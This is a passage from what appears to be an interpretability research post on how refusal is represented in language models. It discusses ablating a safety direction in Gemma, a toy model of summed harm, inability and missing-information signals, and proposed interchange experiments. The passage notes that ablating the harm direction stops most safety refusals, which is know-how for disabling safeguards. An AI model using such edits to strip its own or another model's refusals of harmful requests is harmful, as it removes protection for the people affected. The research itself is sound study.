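The evidence on refusal meets only half of the stricter standard. In Gemma, ablating a safety direction stopped most safety refusals and left many other refusals in place. But ablating any of the four non-safety directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* stopped less than 5% of refusals, even on non-safety requests, so these results don't show the reverse effect. A better estimate of those directions might show it. A search could look for one directly by rewarding directions that stop non-safety refusals and penalising any change in safety refusals.

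### Several parts, one apparent control

Distinct parts can look like a single control when they all feed the same decision. Suppose a model has separate signals for harm, for its own inability and for missing information. It refuses when they add up to more than 4, and it gives the strongest signal as its reason:

| Request and edit | Harm, inability, missing information | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
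| Harmless, no edit | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Answers |
| Harmless, 5 added to harm | 6, 1, 0 | 7 | Refuses, citing safety |
| Harmless, 5 added to inability | 1, 6, 0 | 7 | Refuses, citing inability |
| Harmless, 5 added to missing information | 1, 1, 5 | 7 | Refuses, saying the request is unclear |
| Harmful, harm ablated | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Answers |
| Clearly impossible, harm ablated | 0, 6, 0 | 6 | Refuses, citing inability |
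| Less clearly impossible, harm ablated | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | Answers |

The three signals lie at right angles, but adding to any of them has the same effect on whether the model refuses. Only the model's stated reason differs, depending on which signal the experimenter changed. Ablating the harm signal stops the refusal of the harmful request, and can also stop the last refusal if a harm signal of 2 had helped push the sum above 4. This matches the mixture of stopped and remaining refusals in Gemma. Ablating the inability signal in the example should likewise stop refusals based on inability, but ablating the corresponding directions in Gemma had almost no effect.

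The refusal rate is also poorly suited to finding separate parts. Small steps in very different directions can raise it equally if they have the same component along its gradient, so the model may have several internal signals even when the steering dimensionality is one. The same reasoning applies to the four cognitive domains, since arithmetic and social reasoning both end in a choice of the next token.

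Experiments can separate the parts by recording more than one outcome, such as the decision, the stated reason and which requests the edit affects. An interchange intervention would be a good test of the account in which a model commits to refusing before it specifies why. A researcher could copy only the type-specific part of the activation from a knowledge refusal into the matched safety refusal. If the account is right, the model should still refuse but give lack of knowledge as the reason. If the model answers the request instead, the type-specific part contributes to the decision as well as the explanation.
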